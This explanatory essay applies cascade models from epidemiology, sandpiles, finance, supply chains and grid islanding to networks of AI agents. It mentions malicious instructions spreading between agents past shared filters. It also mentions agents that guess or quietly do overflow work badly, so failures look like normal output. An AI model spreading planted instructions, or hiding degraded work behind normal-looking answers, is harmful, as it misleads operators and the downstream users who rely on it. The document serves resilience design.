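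Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for households. Early in an outbreak, infections outside the home nearly always reach households that the disease has not yet entered, so a model can treat households as "super-individuals", the term used in *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009). The counterpart of kt is a household reproduction number, R*. *Inference of epidemiological parameters from household stratified data* (2016) defines it as the expected number of households that one infected household infects when all the others are susceptible. In *Evaluation of vaccination strategies for SIR epidemics on random networks* (2016), as the number of households grows, the number infected approaches the total from this kind of calculation. With only three or four modules, the rule is a rough guide, because a spreading failure soon reaches modules that have already failed.

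The household models also show that k can be smaller than the number of links on a map of the network. *Threshold behaviour and final outcome of an epidemic on a random network* (2008) calculates the outbreak inside a household separately from the outside contacts of the members who fall ill. Similarly, only agents that have taken up the bad instruction can pass it on. If a third of a module's agents take it up and the 30 bridge links are spread evenly across all its agents, only 10 links can carry the instruction to other modules, and kt falls from 1.2 to 0.4.

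The value of t is easy to underestimate because it covers everything a failed module sends over a link before someone stops it. Even a good filter will probably miss something given enough attempts, as with the malicious posts on Moltbook. While t is small, detecting the failure in half the time roughly halves t. That reduces kt as much as removing half of the bridge links would, without reducing exchange between modules.

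Concentrating the links on fewer partners also limits the spread of failures, because a module can only fail once. If 30 links are split evenly between two neighbouring modules, each neighbour has a 46 per cent chance of failing. An average of 0.92 modules then fail, compared with 1.2 if every link led to a different module.

All of this assumes that each link passes or blocks an instruction independently, which is doubtful for AI agents. If every link has the same filter, an instruction worded to get past one filter will get past all of them. Suppose 100 connected modules have 20 links each, and 4 per cent of malicious instructions get past the shared filter. An instruction still reaches about five modules on average, but 96 out of 100 instructions stop at the first module and the other four reach all 100 modules. An operator who tracked only the average could not distinguish this from independent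 links.

The reason to keep bridge links is the exchange they allow between modules, since keeping them does not reduce contagion. The rule limits each module to 1/t links, or 25 in the example. A sensible operator would stay well below that limit because nobody knows t precisely.

### Shared work

Passing on work relieves the sender, which changes the answer. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a sandpile model, a simple simulation of systems in which most cascades are small and a few are enormous. It runs as follows:

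1. A grain of sand, standing for one unit of load, lands on a random node.
2. If the node now has as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link.
3. Any neighbour that reaches its own limit topples in turn.
4. Each moving grain has a small chance of vanishing (1 per cent in the main simulations), so the network never fills up completely.
5. When no node is at its limit, the cascade is over and the next grain lands.

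The researchers built two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Each node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. They dropped two million grains and counted the cascades that toppled more than 1,000 nodes in one of the networks. Raising p from 0.0005 (about one link between the networks) to 0.075 (about 150 links) cut the chance of such a cascade by 70 per cent.

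In an isolated network, each toppled node topples one more on average, which is the borderline between a cascade that shrinks and one that grows. When the network is linked to a neighbouring network, each toppled node topples an average of 1 − p/4 nodes in its own network and p/4 in the neighbour. At p = 0.075, these averages are 0.981 and 0.019. The share that passes to the neighbour is small, but this happens at every step of a long cascade, and the neighbour usually absorbs what it receives. Adding links inside a single network brings no such benefit.

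Above roughly 0.075, adding links between modules made large cascades more likely again. The added links made it easier for load to return to a module it had left and for cascades to spread in from a neighboring module. Each new link also raised the capacity of the two nodes it joined, so the system held more load when a large cascade began.

Brummitt and colleagues repeated the exercise on maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. They compared the grids with no links between them, with the actual eight, and with sixteen. The largest cascades within a single grid became smaller as links were added. The real maps therefore support only the falling half of the curve, and the later rise comes from the artificial networks. The sandpile model also leaves out the physical laws of electricity flow.

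For AI agents, the closest match is a pair of modules that send each other overflow work, like the freight-booking agents that failed when a boundary stopped them from sharing. In the model, a toppled node sheds its load and can take more at once, whereas an overloaded agent may be out of action for an hour, during which its capacity is lost. The model therefore probably understates the danger of overload. However, Brummitt and colleagues set the rate at which grains vanish so that the largest cascades toppled nearly a whole network, and agents that normally run at 60 per cent of their limit are much further from collapse.

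For these reasons, 7.5 per cent of agents is not a target. The general shape of the curve is more likely to carry over, with results improving as connections are added, up to a point, and then worsening. That shape held when the size of the networks and the number of links per node changed, but only where all nodes had similar numbers of links. An agent economy in which a few hubs have far more links than other agents would not meet that condition.

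### One operator's best number and everyone else's

The number of links that best protects a network from large cascades is a poor choice for preventing small ones. In the same simulations, cascades of up to about 50 nodes became more common with every added link, so an owner who wanted to avoid those would choose no links. For cascades of 100 to 150 nodes, the worst value of p was about 0.05, so an owner would choose either no links or as many as possible. A p of 0.075 was the best choice only for cascades of 400 nodes or more.

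This could mislead an operator who learns from experience. Small failures happen often enough to draw complaints, while large ones may not happen for years. If the operator cuts a few links after each small failure that spread from a neighboring module, the record will improve for a while even as the risk of a large failure grows.

Operators' interests also conflict. The largest cascades across both networks combined grew as links were added, even in the range where each network was becoming safer by its own measure. An owner who cares only about cascades in their own network will still add those links.

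The increase was fairly small, and most of it came from the extra load the new links allowed the system to hold. When Brummitt and colleagues moved links from inside a network to the boundary instead of adding new ones, the largest system-wide cascades hardly grew. Two operators who link their modules could therefore avoid much of the shared harm by not using the link to take on more work.

When two connected networks have unequal capacity, the best number of links between them also differs for each. The researchers joined a network with three internal links per node to one with four, which gave its nodes more capacity. The smaller-capacity network did best with p at about 0.05 and the larger-capacity one with p at about 0.3. Cascades from the larger-capacity network to the smaller-capacity one were about a quarter larger, on average, than those going the other way. For the maps of the real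 grids, where one grid carries more load per node than the other, the researchers likewise concluded that only one owner could have its preferred number of links.

Brummitt and colleagues warned that this could set off an arms race for capacity. Unequal bargaining power is a more immediate worry in an agent economy. A small marketplace may have to accept whatever connection the dominant one offers, and the dominant one has a safety reason to want more links than are good for its partner. This is a reason to give someone other than the two operators a say in how many links there are.

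### Mutual dependence

Links between the two networks look much worse when each network needs the other to function. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) were thinking of power stations that need computers to control them, and computers that need the stations' electricity.

In their model, every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and if it still belongs to the main connected part of its own network. The researchers remove a random share of the nodes in A, along with their partners in B. Some of the surviving nodes in A are now cut off from the main part, so they fail, and so do their partners. Those losses cut off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail too. Failures continue to pass between the networks until no more nodes fail.

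A single random network keeps a main connected part as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average, but two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.45. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps its main connected part until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, whereas the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent.

The pair also fails with less warning. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes how an interdependent system collapses abruptly, whereas a single network breaks down gradually. In the example with four links, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work just before the critical point, and almost none work just after it.

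Hubs, the nodes with very many links, hold a single network together when failures are random. Interdependence also removes this protection, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node is cut off. For the same average number of links, interdependent networks with hubs were more fragile than those without.

Dependency links in this model can only add risk, because a node can't send work or get help through them. The sandpile model has the opposite bias, because no node depends on a neighbour to run. Brummitt and colleagues suggested that the choice between some links and none might depend on which kind of failure matters more.

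An agent economy could easily develop such mutual needs. A payments module might need an identity module to confirm each buyer, while the identity agents stop if the payments module fails to settle their computing bills. But Buldyrev and colleagues assume harsher conditions than most agents would face. Two agents cut off from the main network can often keep trading with each other, and many agents have a second supplier. An operator can build on this by giving important agents an alternative partner and ensuring that at least one side of each pair can run for a while without the other. If the identity agents hold a week's prepaid computing time, for example, a payments failure doesn't immediately cause an identity failure.

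### Credit

Agents that buy now and settle later owe each other money, and an agent that isn't paid may be unable to pay others. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) studied this kind of cascade among banks and found that dense links are the safest arrangement when losses are small but among the most dangerous when losses are large.

Take ten banks that each earn 20 and owe 19 to outsiders, such as depositors and staff, who have first claim on the money. Each bank has a surplus of 1. The banks also owe one another large sums, spread equally among the banks in the same group. Now one bank's earnings fall by 8 or by 12. Applying the paper's model gives these results:

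| Fall in one bank's earnings | Structure | Banks that default | Loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One group of ten | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Two separate groups of five | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | One group of ten | 10 | 2 |
| 12 | Two separate groups of five | 5 | 7 |

When earnings fall by 8, the bank's own surplus covers 1 and its creditors are short by 7. The nine creditors in the undivided network lose about 0.8 each, which their surpluses can cover, but the four creditors in a half lose 1.75 each and default. When earnings fall by 12, even the nine creditors lose more than their surplus of 1 each, and their defaults add to one another's losses. Creditors default when the fall in earnings exceeds the combined surplus of all the banks in the group, which is 10 for the undivided network and 5 for each half.

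With a loss of 12, division saves five banks but raises the loss to outsiders, shown in the last column, from 2 to 7, because the group that takes the loss can't draw on the other group's surplus. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the outsiders' claims as a second shock absorber, and weakly linked groups work well against large losses partly because outsiders absorb some of the damage. If a module of trading agents fails behind a boundary, its customers may bear losses that other modules would otherwise have shared. An operator who compares structures only by the number of failed agents will miss these losses.

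Several simultaneous losses have the same effect as a single larger one. If two banks suffer losses instead of one, the undivided network collapses when each loses 5 rather than 10. Increasing all the debts between banks by the same factor also makes the system more fragile, whatever its structure. Agents can therefore reduce this risk without removing a link by paying in advance, or by settling every few minutes instead of monthly.

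In *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012), firms own shares in one another, and a firm whose value falls below a threshold loses further value to the costs of failure. The paper distinguishes two ways firms can be more connected: integration, which is how much of each firm other firms own, and diversification, which is how many owners share that stake.

The economists simulated 100 firms, each half-owned by other firms, and wiped out one firm's own assets. A firm failed if its value dropped below 93 per cent of its starting level. When firms had an average of three partners or fewer, less than 20 per cent failed, because the network was in disconnected pieces. With about 5 to 15 partners, failures spread widely. With more partners than that, fewer firms failed, because no firm had much at stake in any other.

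Greater integration, meaning that firms owned more of one another, at first made failures spread further. At very high levels of integration, a firm depended so little on its own assets that the initial failure became less likely.

Moderate diversification was the most dangerous, whereas in the sandpile model a moderate number of links was the safest. Someone who chose a moderate number of credit links based on the sandpile model could therefore end up with the worst structure. Acemoglu and colleagues found something similar for small losses. A ring, in which each bank owes all its debt to one other bank, is the least stable arrangement, and spreading the debt evenly is the most stable.

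Elliott and colleagues also divided the 100 firms into ten groups of ten and varied the share of links that stayed inside the groups. Networks with three or five partners per firm generally suffered more failures than those with seven or nine, until about 95 per cent of links were internal. Above that share, the order reversed, because networks with fewer links broke into separate pieces sooner. For ten equal groups, 95 per cent corresponds to a Q of about 0.85, which is far more modular than most existing networks, so partly dividing a credit network might achieve little.

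Whether to divide a network at all depends on how common large losses are. *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks* (Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo, 2017) identifies the network structure that minimizes expected defaults among firms for different patterns of loss. The best structure links every firm to every other when large losses are rare enough, and splits the firms into the smallest possible groups when they are common enough. In intermediate cases, the best structure can be medium-sized groups, or one network in which each firm has strong links to some firms and weak links to others.

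Firms left to themselves choose well in the two extreme cases. When medium-sized groups would be best, they tend to form some groups that are too large and leave the remaining firms in one that is too small. In an earlier working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues explain that private choices can go wrong because a bank considers how its failure would affect its direct creditors, but not anyone beyond them.

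*Systemic risk shifting in financial networks* (Elliott, Georg and Hazell, 2021) gives a more self-interested reason. In its model, the best structure for society has strong links within groups and weak links between them, and banks invest in different things from their closest partners. But shareholders can't lose more than their stake, so they gain if their bank fails at the same time as its partners, because outside creditors then bear more of the loss. German lending records fit this account. When two banks moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the similarity of their business loans, their net lending to each other rose by about 31 per cent. That pattern could have other causes, but an agent company with limited liability would have the same incentive.

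### Matching the model to the link

None of these models was built for AI agents, so the choice among them has to depend on their assumptions. Much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether sending something relieves the sender and whether a small amount of it can make the receiver fail.

| What the link carries | Does sending it relieve the sender? | Can a small amount bring down the receiver? | Risk of a large failure as links are added |
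|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | No | Yes, one may be enough | Rises, and steeply near kt = 1 |
| Shared work | Yes | Only if the receiver is near its limit | Falls, then rises |
| Something each side needs | No | Yes, if there is no substitute | Rises |
| Credit | Partly, as creditors share the loss | Only if the loss exceeds the receiver's surplus | Depends on the size of the loss and how evenly creditors share it |

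An agent that passes on a false belief still holds it, and each agent that hears it can be just as misled, so extra links only add routes for the failure to spread. Extra links can help with a backlog of 20 bookings, because five agents can clear it by taking four each. Credit losses can also be divided among creditors, but they start to spread again once they exceed what the creditors can absorb.

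Real links between agents rarely carry just one of these. When a freight module passes on a booking, it may add a note in ordinary language and send a bill at the end of the month, so the same link shares work, carries messages and extends credit. Suppose an operator leaves 150 such links between two modules, as the sandpile result might suggest. If t is 0.04, a contagion in one module is almost certain to reach the other. To limit the chance of crossing to 10 per cent, t would have to be about 0.0007.

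It is therefore better to separate the channels and choose the number of links for each. Bookings can cross as forms with fixed fields and no room for instructions, over as many links as the workload needs. Free-text messages can go through a few closely checked links. Paying in advance removes most of the credit risk but ties up money.

Unlike grains of sand, agents can also refuse work. An agent near its limit can turn down overflow work, which stops the cascade from growing but leaves the sender overloaded. An operator who relies on this should check that the agents do refuse, because a language model that accepts the work and does it badly would turn an overload into errors for other agents to pass on.

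In this approach, overload sets a minimum number of links and contagion sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the operator can lower t with stricter formats and faster detection, or hold larger reserves so that each module needs less help from the others. Cutting links without doing either would replace contagion cascades with overload cascades.

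## Counting what separation costs: evidence from supply chains

Nobody has measured the everyday loss from dividing AI agents into modules, which is c in the inequality c < p × (D − d). Economists have estimated the equivalent loss for countries, because many governments want their industries to buy less from abroad. A country is a reasonable stand-in for a module, since its firms deal mostly with each other and its imports and exports are the bridge links.

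### The price of buying at home

*Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, a chapter of the OECD's *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (2025), compares two simulated versions of the world economy. One is fully interconnected. In the other, called "localised", every country puts a 25 per cent tariff on all imported goods, subsidises domestic production and restricts how much its firms can source abroad.

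In the localised world, trade was over 18 per cent lower and real GDP over 5 per cent lower. Countries lost between 1.1 and 12.2 per cent of GDP, depending on their role in international production. According to Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns*, Canada and the UK could lose more than 10 per cent, India and China would lose least, and no country would gain.

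The economists also simulated a set of supply shocks. GDP, production and consumption were about as stable in the localised world as in the interconnected one, but more than half of the economies had less stable GDP in the localised world.

Both sides of the inequality therefore seem to count against separation. Suppose c is 5 per cent of a year's output and a serious shock comes once in ten years. Separation is then worthwhile only if it saves more than half a year's output per shock. A simulation that found little difference in stability gives no reason to expect a saving of that size.

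The 5 per cent figure is for a drastic policy, and milder ones cost less. The OECD also simulated a 10 per cent cut in trade between its members and six large non-member economies, including China and India. GDP fell by 0 to about 1.7 per cent, depending on the country and the method. The chapter also cites estimates by International Monetary Fund staff that splitting the world into rival blocs would cost from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent of global output. Much of that range came from different assumptions about how severe the split would be and how easily buyers could switch suppliers.

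### Why home supply was no steadier

A country that stops importing steel depends on its own steelworks. If a flood closes them, it has fewer other places to buy steel from.

This is roughly what the OECD found when it traced how a production shock in one industry affects others. Domestic shocks usually did more harm than foreign ones, because most industries rely more on domestic inputs and foreign markets offer more alternatives. When the shock began with a foreign supplier or customer, the effect was typically about a hundredth the size of the shock. In food-web terms, most trade links dampen disturbances, because a shortage raises the price and buyers go elsewhere. In a small share of cases, however, the response was more than three times the original shock.

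The pandemic was a harder case because suppliers everywhere were in trouble. Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2021), in *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic*, modelled 64 countries whose lockdowns kept people from working. About a quarter of the fall in GDP came through international supply chains. In their model, countries generally could not have avoided that loss by buying at home, because their domestic suppliers were under lockdown as well.

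Separation from foreign suppliers reduces a factory's losses when foreign supply falls by more than domestic supply. Suppose a factory buys 70 per cent of its inputs at home and 30 per cent abroad, and a lockdown cuts domestic supply by 20 per cent. If foreign supply falls by 10 per cent, the factory loses 17 per cent of its inputs, compared with 20 per cent if it had bought everything at home. If foreign supply falls by 30 per cent, the factory loses 23 per cent, so it would have lost less by buying everything at home.

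Separation could protect a country whose suppliers had stricter lockdowns than its own, while trade cushioned countries whose own lockdowns were stricter than their suppliers'. Few governments could have known in 2019 which group they would be in.

The concentration of supply may matter more than its distance. *Policies to strengthen the resilience of global value chains* estimated domestic losses from pandemic shocks abroad and found them particularly large where supply was concentrated in few countries. Supply is most concentrated when a country buys only from itself.

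### One stopped supplier

These averages cover whole industries, and they can hide what happens to a firm that can't get one particular part. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) recount how strikes at two General Motors parts plants in 1998 led 100 other parts plants to shut down, and then 26 assembly plants. The company lost an estimated $2.83 billion in earnings. The shutdowns are unusually easy to trace because the trouble began at a known place and time, but this is one dramatic case with no comparison group.

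Natural disasters allow a better test, because storms and earthquakes hit firms regardless of how well they are run. Researchers can check whether the damaged firms' customers are harmed too. As Elliott and colleagues report, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) found that a disaster at a supplier severely disrupts its customers' production and also hurts those customers' other suppliers.

The harm to other suppliers is the more revealing result. A carmaker that can't get brakes also stops buying seats, whereas if its suppliers were interchangeable, the loss of one would bring the rest more orders. The evidence also suggests that firms held too little stock to avoid disruption and needed perhaps several quarters to adjust their supply relationships.

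Carvalho and colleagues (2021) traced shocks from the 2011 earthquake in Japan through supply networks to places far from the damage. Some of Toyota's trouble came from firms several steps up its supply chain, so it set out to map the whole network. The map reportedly reached the tenth level of the chain and covered 400,000 items, but was still unfinished.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the OECD's finding that effects shrink a hundredfold. The discrepancy probably arises partly because the OECD's analysis divides the economy into 23 broad sectors and lets buyers switch among the suppliers within each. A firm that needs one specific chip next week can't do that. The OECD warns that broad categories can hide problems in goods such as semiconductors and make substitution look easier than it is.

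### A cliff in reliability

Elliott and colleagues calculated that having two suppliers for each part protects a long supply chain well up to a point, beyond which the protection fails all at once.

In the simplest version of their model, every product needs two inputs, and each input has two possible suppliers. Each supply link works with probability x, independently of the others. The suppliers also need two inputs each, and so on up the chain. Let r be the reliability of the network, the share of firms that can produce. Then:

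1. A given supplier delivers if it can produce and the link works, which has probability xr.
2. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)², so the input arrives with probability 1 − (1 − xr)².
3. The firm needs both inputs, so it can produce with the square of that probability.

In a very long chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, and r must be the same for both:

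r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

Zero always solves this equation. For the other solutions, substituting u = xr gives x = 1/(u(2 − u)²). The right-hand side is smallest when u is 2/3, where x is 27/32 (about 0.844) and r is 64/81 (about 0.79). For any smaller x, zero is the only solution.

So at x = 0.85, about 86 per cent of firms can produce, and at x = 0.84 none can. The first column of results in the table follows from this equation. The second column allows a third supplier for each input. In the third column, firms have no fixed suppliers and place two orders for each input with suppliers they know can produce, though each order may still go wrong.

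| Chance that a link works (x) | Two fixed suppliers | Three fixed suppliers | Two orders on an open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | over 99% | 98% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 99% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 71% |

A third supplier lowers the threshold from 0.844 to about 0.65, and a fourth would lower it to about 0.52. An open market has no threshold, and its reliability declines smoothly as links get worse.

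The cliff appears only when the product has at least two essential inputs and the chain is long. If each firm relies on only one input, with two possible suppliers, reliability also falls to zero (at x = 0.5), but gradually. A slight weakening of every link does much more damage in a long chain than in a short one. When x falls from 0.85 to 0.80, a five-stage chain goes from delivering 90 per cent of the time to 74 per cent, while a ten-stage chain goes from 87 to 42 per cent.

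No real economy drops to zero. In the model, a firm that lacks an input stops completely and has no stock. Elliott and colleagues also treat the wider economy as many separate supply networks, only some of which are fragile at any time, so a small shock destroys a fraction of total output. The damage can then spread, because goods that the failed networks used to sell on the open market become scarcer and more expensive, and the higher costs can make other networks fragile.

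### Why firms stop at the edge

Firms can raise x by spending money on visiting suppliers, querying odd orders before mistakes happen, and writing better contracts. One might expect them to spend enough to stay well away from a cliff.

Elliott and colleagues show why firms often end up close to the threshold. When suppliers are very reliable, a firm needs only one good link for each input. Goods are also plentiful, so competition cuts the profit from being able to produce. Firms therefore spend less on their links, and x falls. Near the threshold, a tiny further fall would stop many firms from producing. Those still running would earn more, so spending on links would become profitable again. Over a range of costs and profits, the two pressures balance almost exactly at the threshold. The economists proved this for products with three or more inputs, and their numerical exercises suggest that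 it holds for two.

This outcome is inefficient because each firm counts only its own profit. A more reliable firm also helps its customers, their customers and the final product's buyers, but it doesn't collect those gains. Near the threshold, output would rise enormously if every firm spent slightly more on reliability, so a planner who ran the whole network would always spend more and would never choose to be near the threshold.

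The resulting network copes well with a fire in one factory or a strike in another, but not with a shock that makes every link slightly worse, such as tighter credit or congested ports. Warning firms about such a shock may not help, since each would still prefer the others to pay to prevent it.

A small subsidy doesn't help much either, because firms in the fragile range cut their own spending by about as much as the subsidy adds. A large, permanent subsidy can work, and so can a quick response to the shock itself, such as sending soldiers to replace missing transport workers. One sign that a network is in the fragile range is that a change in profitability alters how reliably firms produce but barely changes their spending on links.

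The model supports separation in one situation, when links to distant countries fail more often than domestic ones, because bringing production home then raises x. Elliott and colleagues expect this to bring little benefit for products with short supply chains, but think it could be quite effective for complex products with long ones.

### Cheaper ways to survive a lost supplier

Faster switching does the most to remove the cliff, as the last column of the table shows. Its main drawback is that firms must give up custom-made parts for standard ones that several suppliers can provide. The protection is also incomplete if the substitutes are worse. Elliott and colleagues point out that firms may then keep running but produce inferior goods, which their customers then use as inputs.

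Firms can also add suppliers. Each one costs money to find, check and keep interested, and splitting an order may lose a bulk discount. But the third supplier in the table raises reliability from 86 to 99 per cent at x = 0.85, and most of its value comes from moving the threshold far away. The firm that pays for this supplier gets only part of that value, which gives an operator a reason to require one.

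A stock of an input lets a firm keep producing after its supply is interrupted, until it finds a replacement. If holding stock costs a fifth of its value per year, four weeks' supply adds about 1.5 per cent to the input's price, and three months' supply adds 5 per cent. A firm that can switch in a week needs far less stock than one that takes two quarters, so stocks and faster switching are worth planning together.

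Separation is the worst of the remedies on these figures. In the OECD's scenario, it costs over 5 per cent of GDP every year and does not reliably make economies more stable. The comparison is a little unfair, because that cost falls on a whole economy, while a firm can limit its stocks to the few inputs whose shortage would halt production. But this also favours the other remedies, because an operator can apply them to one dependency at a time.

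### The case for buying at home

People who favour domestic sourcing often worry more about hostile suppliers than about accidents. The OECD reports a rise in one kind of dependence that concerns them, where a country buys a product from far fewer suppliers than the world market offers. China was the main supplier in 5 per cent of these cases in the late 1990s and in 30 per cent by the early 2020s.

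A hostile supplier is worse than a flood because it can pick the product with no substitute and wait until stocks are low. Even the threat of cutting off supply may be enough to win concessions. Results for a stylised set of shocks are a poor guide to the harm an opponent could do by choosing the most damaging one. If firms spend as little on protecting their supply as Elliott and colleagues predict, the market cannot be relied on to prepare.

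This is a good argument for protecting some goods, but it doesn't justify a tariff on all of them. The OECD calls a dependency critical when the product is important, its supply is at risk and there are few alternatives. Most trade doesn't fit that definition, and even when it does, a supplier in a third country may be cheaper than a factory at home. At the launch of the review, the OECD recommended looking to Latin America and Africa for minerals and to India for pharmaceuticals. That advice doesn't help with the 52 products, out of 4,839, that only one country exported in 2017–19. For those, an importer can stockpile, produce at home or find a substitute.

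Dependence is also mutual. When China buys from unusually few suppliers, OECD countries are usually the main ones. A government that cuts off its customers therefore risks losing supplies of its own. That risk is a deterrent, and a country that separates completely gives it up. No one knows how much the deterrent would be worth in a serious conflict, and people who expect such a conflict have reason to accept larger economic losses from separation than the average figures would justify.

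### When the suppliers are software

Much of what makes separation expensive for countries doesn't apply to AI agents. A country can't move a foreign copper mine inside its borders, but an operator can run a copy of a translation agent in every module for little more than the price of the computing. For services like this, c could be far below 5 per cent. It could be far higher for a marketplace, which is valuable because it brings many buyers and sellers together, or for anything an operator can't copy, such as a company's private data or a bank's licence. The national figures are therefore a poor estimate of c for agents, and experiments on teams of agents measure the lost performance more directly.

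Cheap copying also makes it more practical to keep second and third suppliers. An agent's owner has to pay for another contract, check that both services interpret requests the same way, and send the backup enough regular work to know that it works. This probably costs much less than a factory pays to qualify a new brake supplier.

The formula assumes that links fail independently, but two suppliers may run on the same model. Suppose each supplier fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together 1 per cent of the time. If half of each supplier's failures come from a shared model that is down 5 per cent of the time, they fail together about 5.3 per cent of the time. Adding a third supplier on that model would hardly help, because all three would still fail whenever the model is down.

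An operator can check this with the OECD's measure of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. The OECD treats 0.2, the value for five equal suppliers, as fairly high. Ten agent vendors with equal shares score only 0.1. But if eight of them run on one model and the other two on another, the score by model is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The operator should also calculate the score for cloud hosts and payment services, since the OECD warns that digitalisation can leave supply chains reliant on a few global service providers.

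Agents should do best at switching suppliers, because a purchasing agent can approach a new supplier in seconds if both use the same message format. But thousands of agents could switch at once. In the model's open market, any supplier that can produce can fill every order. Real suppliers can be overloaded, as the energy sellers were when shopping agents swamped them one after another. Fast switching therefore requires either spare capacity at the suppliers that receive the extra orders or a limit on how quickly agents can switch.

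Stockpiling is useful for some inputs and pointless for others. Prepaid computing time stays usable for months, but a stored market price may be wrong within a second. An agent that depends on live information needs a second source, or a safe way to stop if its main source fails.

The cliff might also be harder to see among agents. Firms in the model stop when an input is missing, but agents may guess, as the booking agent did with the departure airport. The network would then appear to run normally while the quality of its work collapsed, much as firms with poor substitutes pass on inferior goods. An operator who tracks only whether agents respond would miss this, so some checks have to test whether the answers are correct.

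Agent vendors have nearly the same reason as firms to spend too little on reliability. A vendor whose agent works four steps upstream of a payment doesn't bear the losses of customers it has never heard of. A platform operator can act as the planner by setting a minimum delivery rate, or a minimum number of independent suppliers, for the agents that many others depend on. These agents deserve priority because, in the model, one product at the edge puts every product that relies on it at the edge too. The minimum has to be well above what vendors would choose on their own, or it will mostly replace spending they had already planned.

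## Splitting the network in an emergency: evidence from power grids

An operator can leave the network connected and split it only when a failure starts to spread, instead of keeping permanent boundaries between modules. Grid engineers call this islanding. They disconnect selected power lines to divide one grid into several, each meant to run alone until the operators can reconnect them. In an agent economy, most of the lost exchange would then occur only while the network was split. This approach depends on splitting the network in time and on having parts that can run alone, and European grids have had trouble with both.

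### How engineers plan a split

Supply and demand in a power grid must match from second to second. Europe's large generators turn in step, which keeps the current alternating at 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. At about 47.5 Hz they disconnect to prevent damage, and the grid blacks out.

An islanding plan must specify when to split the grid, where to cut it, which customers to disconnect afterwards and how to reconnect. Splitting early may be unnecessary, but splitting late leaves each island in poor condition from the start. A common signal to split is that groups of generators are falling out of step with each other.

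To choose which lines to open, engineers first identify coherent groups, meaning generators that speed up and slow down together after a shock. They keep each group in one island and cut between groups, since generators that swing against each other will probably lose synchrony anyway. Among the cuts that do this, a computer looks for the one that leaves the smallest gap between supply and demand in each island, or the one with the smallest disrupted flow, which is the total power on the lines that the cut would open.

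These two goals can favour different cuts. Suppose engineers can separate a region from the rest of the grid in either of two places. Cut A opens one line that brings 400 megawatts (MW) into the region and another that takes 380 MW out. Cut B opens a single line that brings in 100 MW. Cut A leaves the region only 20 MW short, but it disrupts 780 MW of flow, which shifts to other lines and may overload them. Cut B leaves the region 100 MW short but disrupts only 100 MW of flow. Engineers would choose A if they mainly feared a shortage and B if they mainly feared further line failures.

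Even 50 substations can be divided into two groups in more than 500 trillion ways, too many to check in the time available. Engineers narrow the search by first fixing which group each set of coherent generators belongs to. They then use fast approximate methods, some of which are closely related to Newman's eigenvector method for finding modules, with each line weighted by the power it carries.

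After the split, an island that is short of power sheds load, meaning it cuts off some of its customers. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes Italy's plan for doing this. As the frequency fell from 49.7 to 49.1 Hz, relays would disconnect the pumps that refill reservoirs, since pumping can be postponed. Between 48.8 and 47.7 Hz, they would disconnect customers in about 14 steps, each shedding 3 to 5 per cent of an area's load. All of this was supposed to happen before the generators disconnected at 47.5 Hz.

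Two islands can rejoin only when their frequencies and voltages nearly match and their currents rise and fall almost together. Automatic devices check this and block the reconnection if the mismatch is too large.

Planned islands are rarely tested in real emergencies, and the results from the Italian blackout are discouraging. Relays acted to separate two areas in southern Italy, each around one power station, but only one of the two islands survived. Attempts to disconnect another 31 generating units from the grid and keep them running, so that they could help with the restart, succeeded for eight.

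### Three grids that came apart

In the larger separations in the table, protective devices opened lines one after another as each became overloaded or unstable, so nobody chose where the grid would break. These events are therefore better evidence about what happens to an island than about how well engineers can design one.

| Event | Did the rest keep its supply? | Could the separated part run alone? | What the links did for recovery |
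|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2003 | Yes, almost everywhere | No, it went dark in two and a half minutes | Neighbouring countries re-energised the north |
| Europe, 2006 | All three islands stayed up | Yes, but over 15 million western households lost supply | Operators rejoined the islands in 38 minutes |
| Europe, 2021 | Both islands stayed up | Yes, with little loss | Cables from other grids sent help, and the halves rejoined in about an hour |
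| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Yes, apart from a small area of France | No, both countries lost all supply | France and Morocco helped Spain to restart, and Spain later helped Portugal |

The Italian blackout began in Switzerland at 3:01 a.m., when electricity jumped from a line to a tree and the line shut down. A second line took over its load, which it could carry for only about 15 minutes. Under their checklist, the Swiss operators were supposed to ask Italy to switch off its pumps, which were drawing about 3,500 MW, and UCTE concluded that this would have been enough. Instead, they phoned after ten minutes, having spent part of that time trying and failing to restore the first line, and asked Italy to import 300 MW less. The Swiss and Italian operators later disagreed about whether the call had mentioned the failed line. At 3:25 the second line failed too, and about 12 seconds later Italy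 had lost nearly all its connections to the north.

Italy was then short of 6,646 MW, about a quarter of its demand. Its relays disconnected 10,900 MW of load, which should have been more than enough. But the voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during those 12 seconds, and generators kept tripping, so the country lost another 7,500 MW of supply. UCTE concluded that the Italian grid had no chance of running as an island after separating in that condition. One weak line to Slovenia also stayed connected for a while, and voltages in the north-east stayed low until it disconnected.

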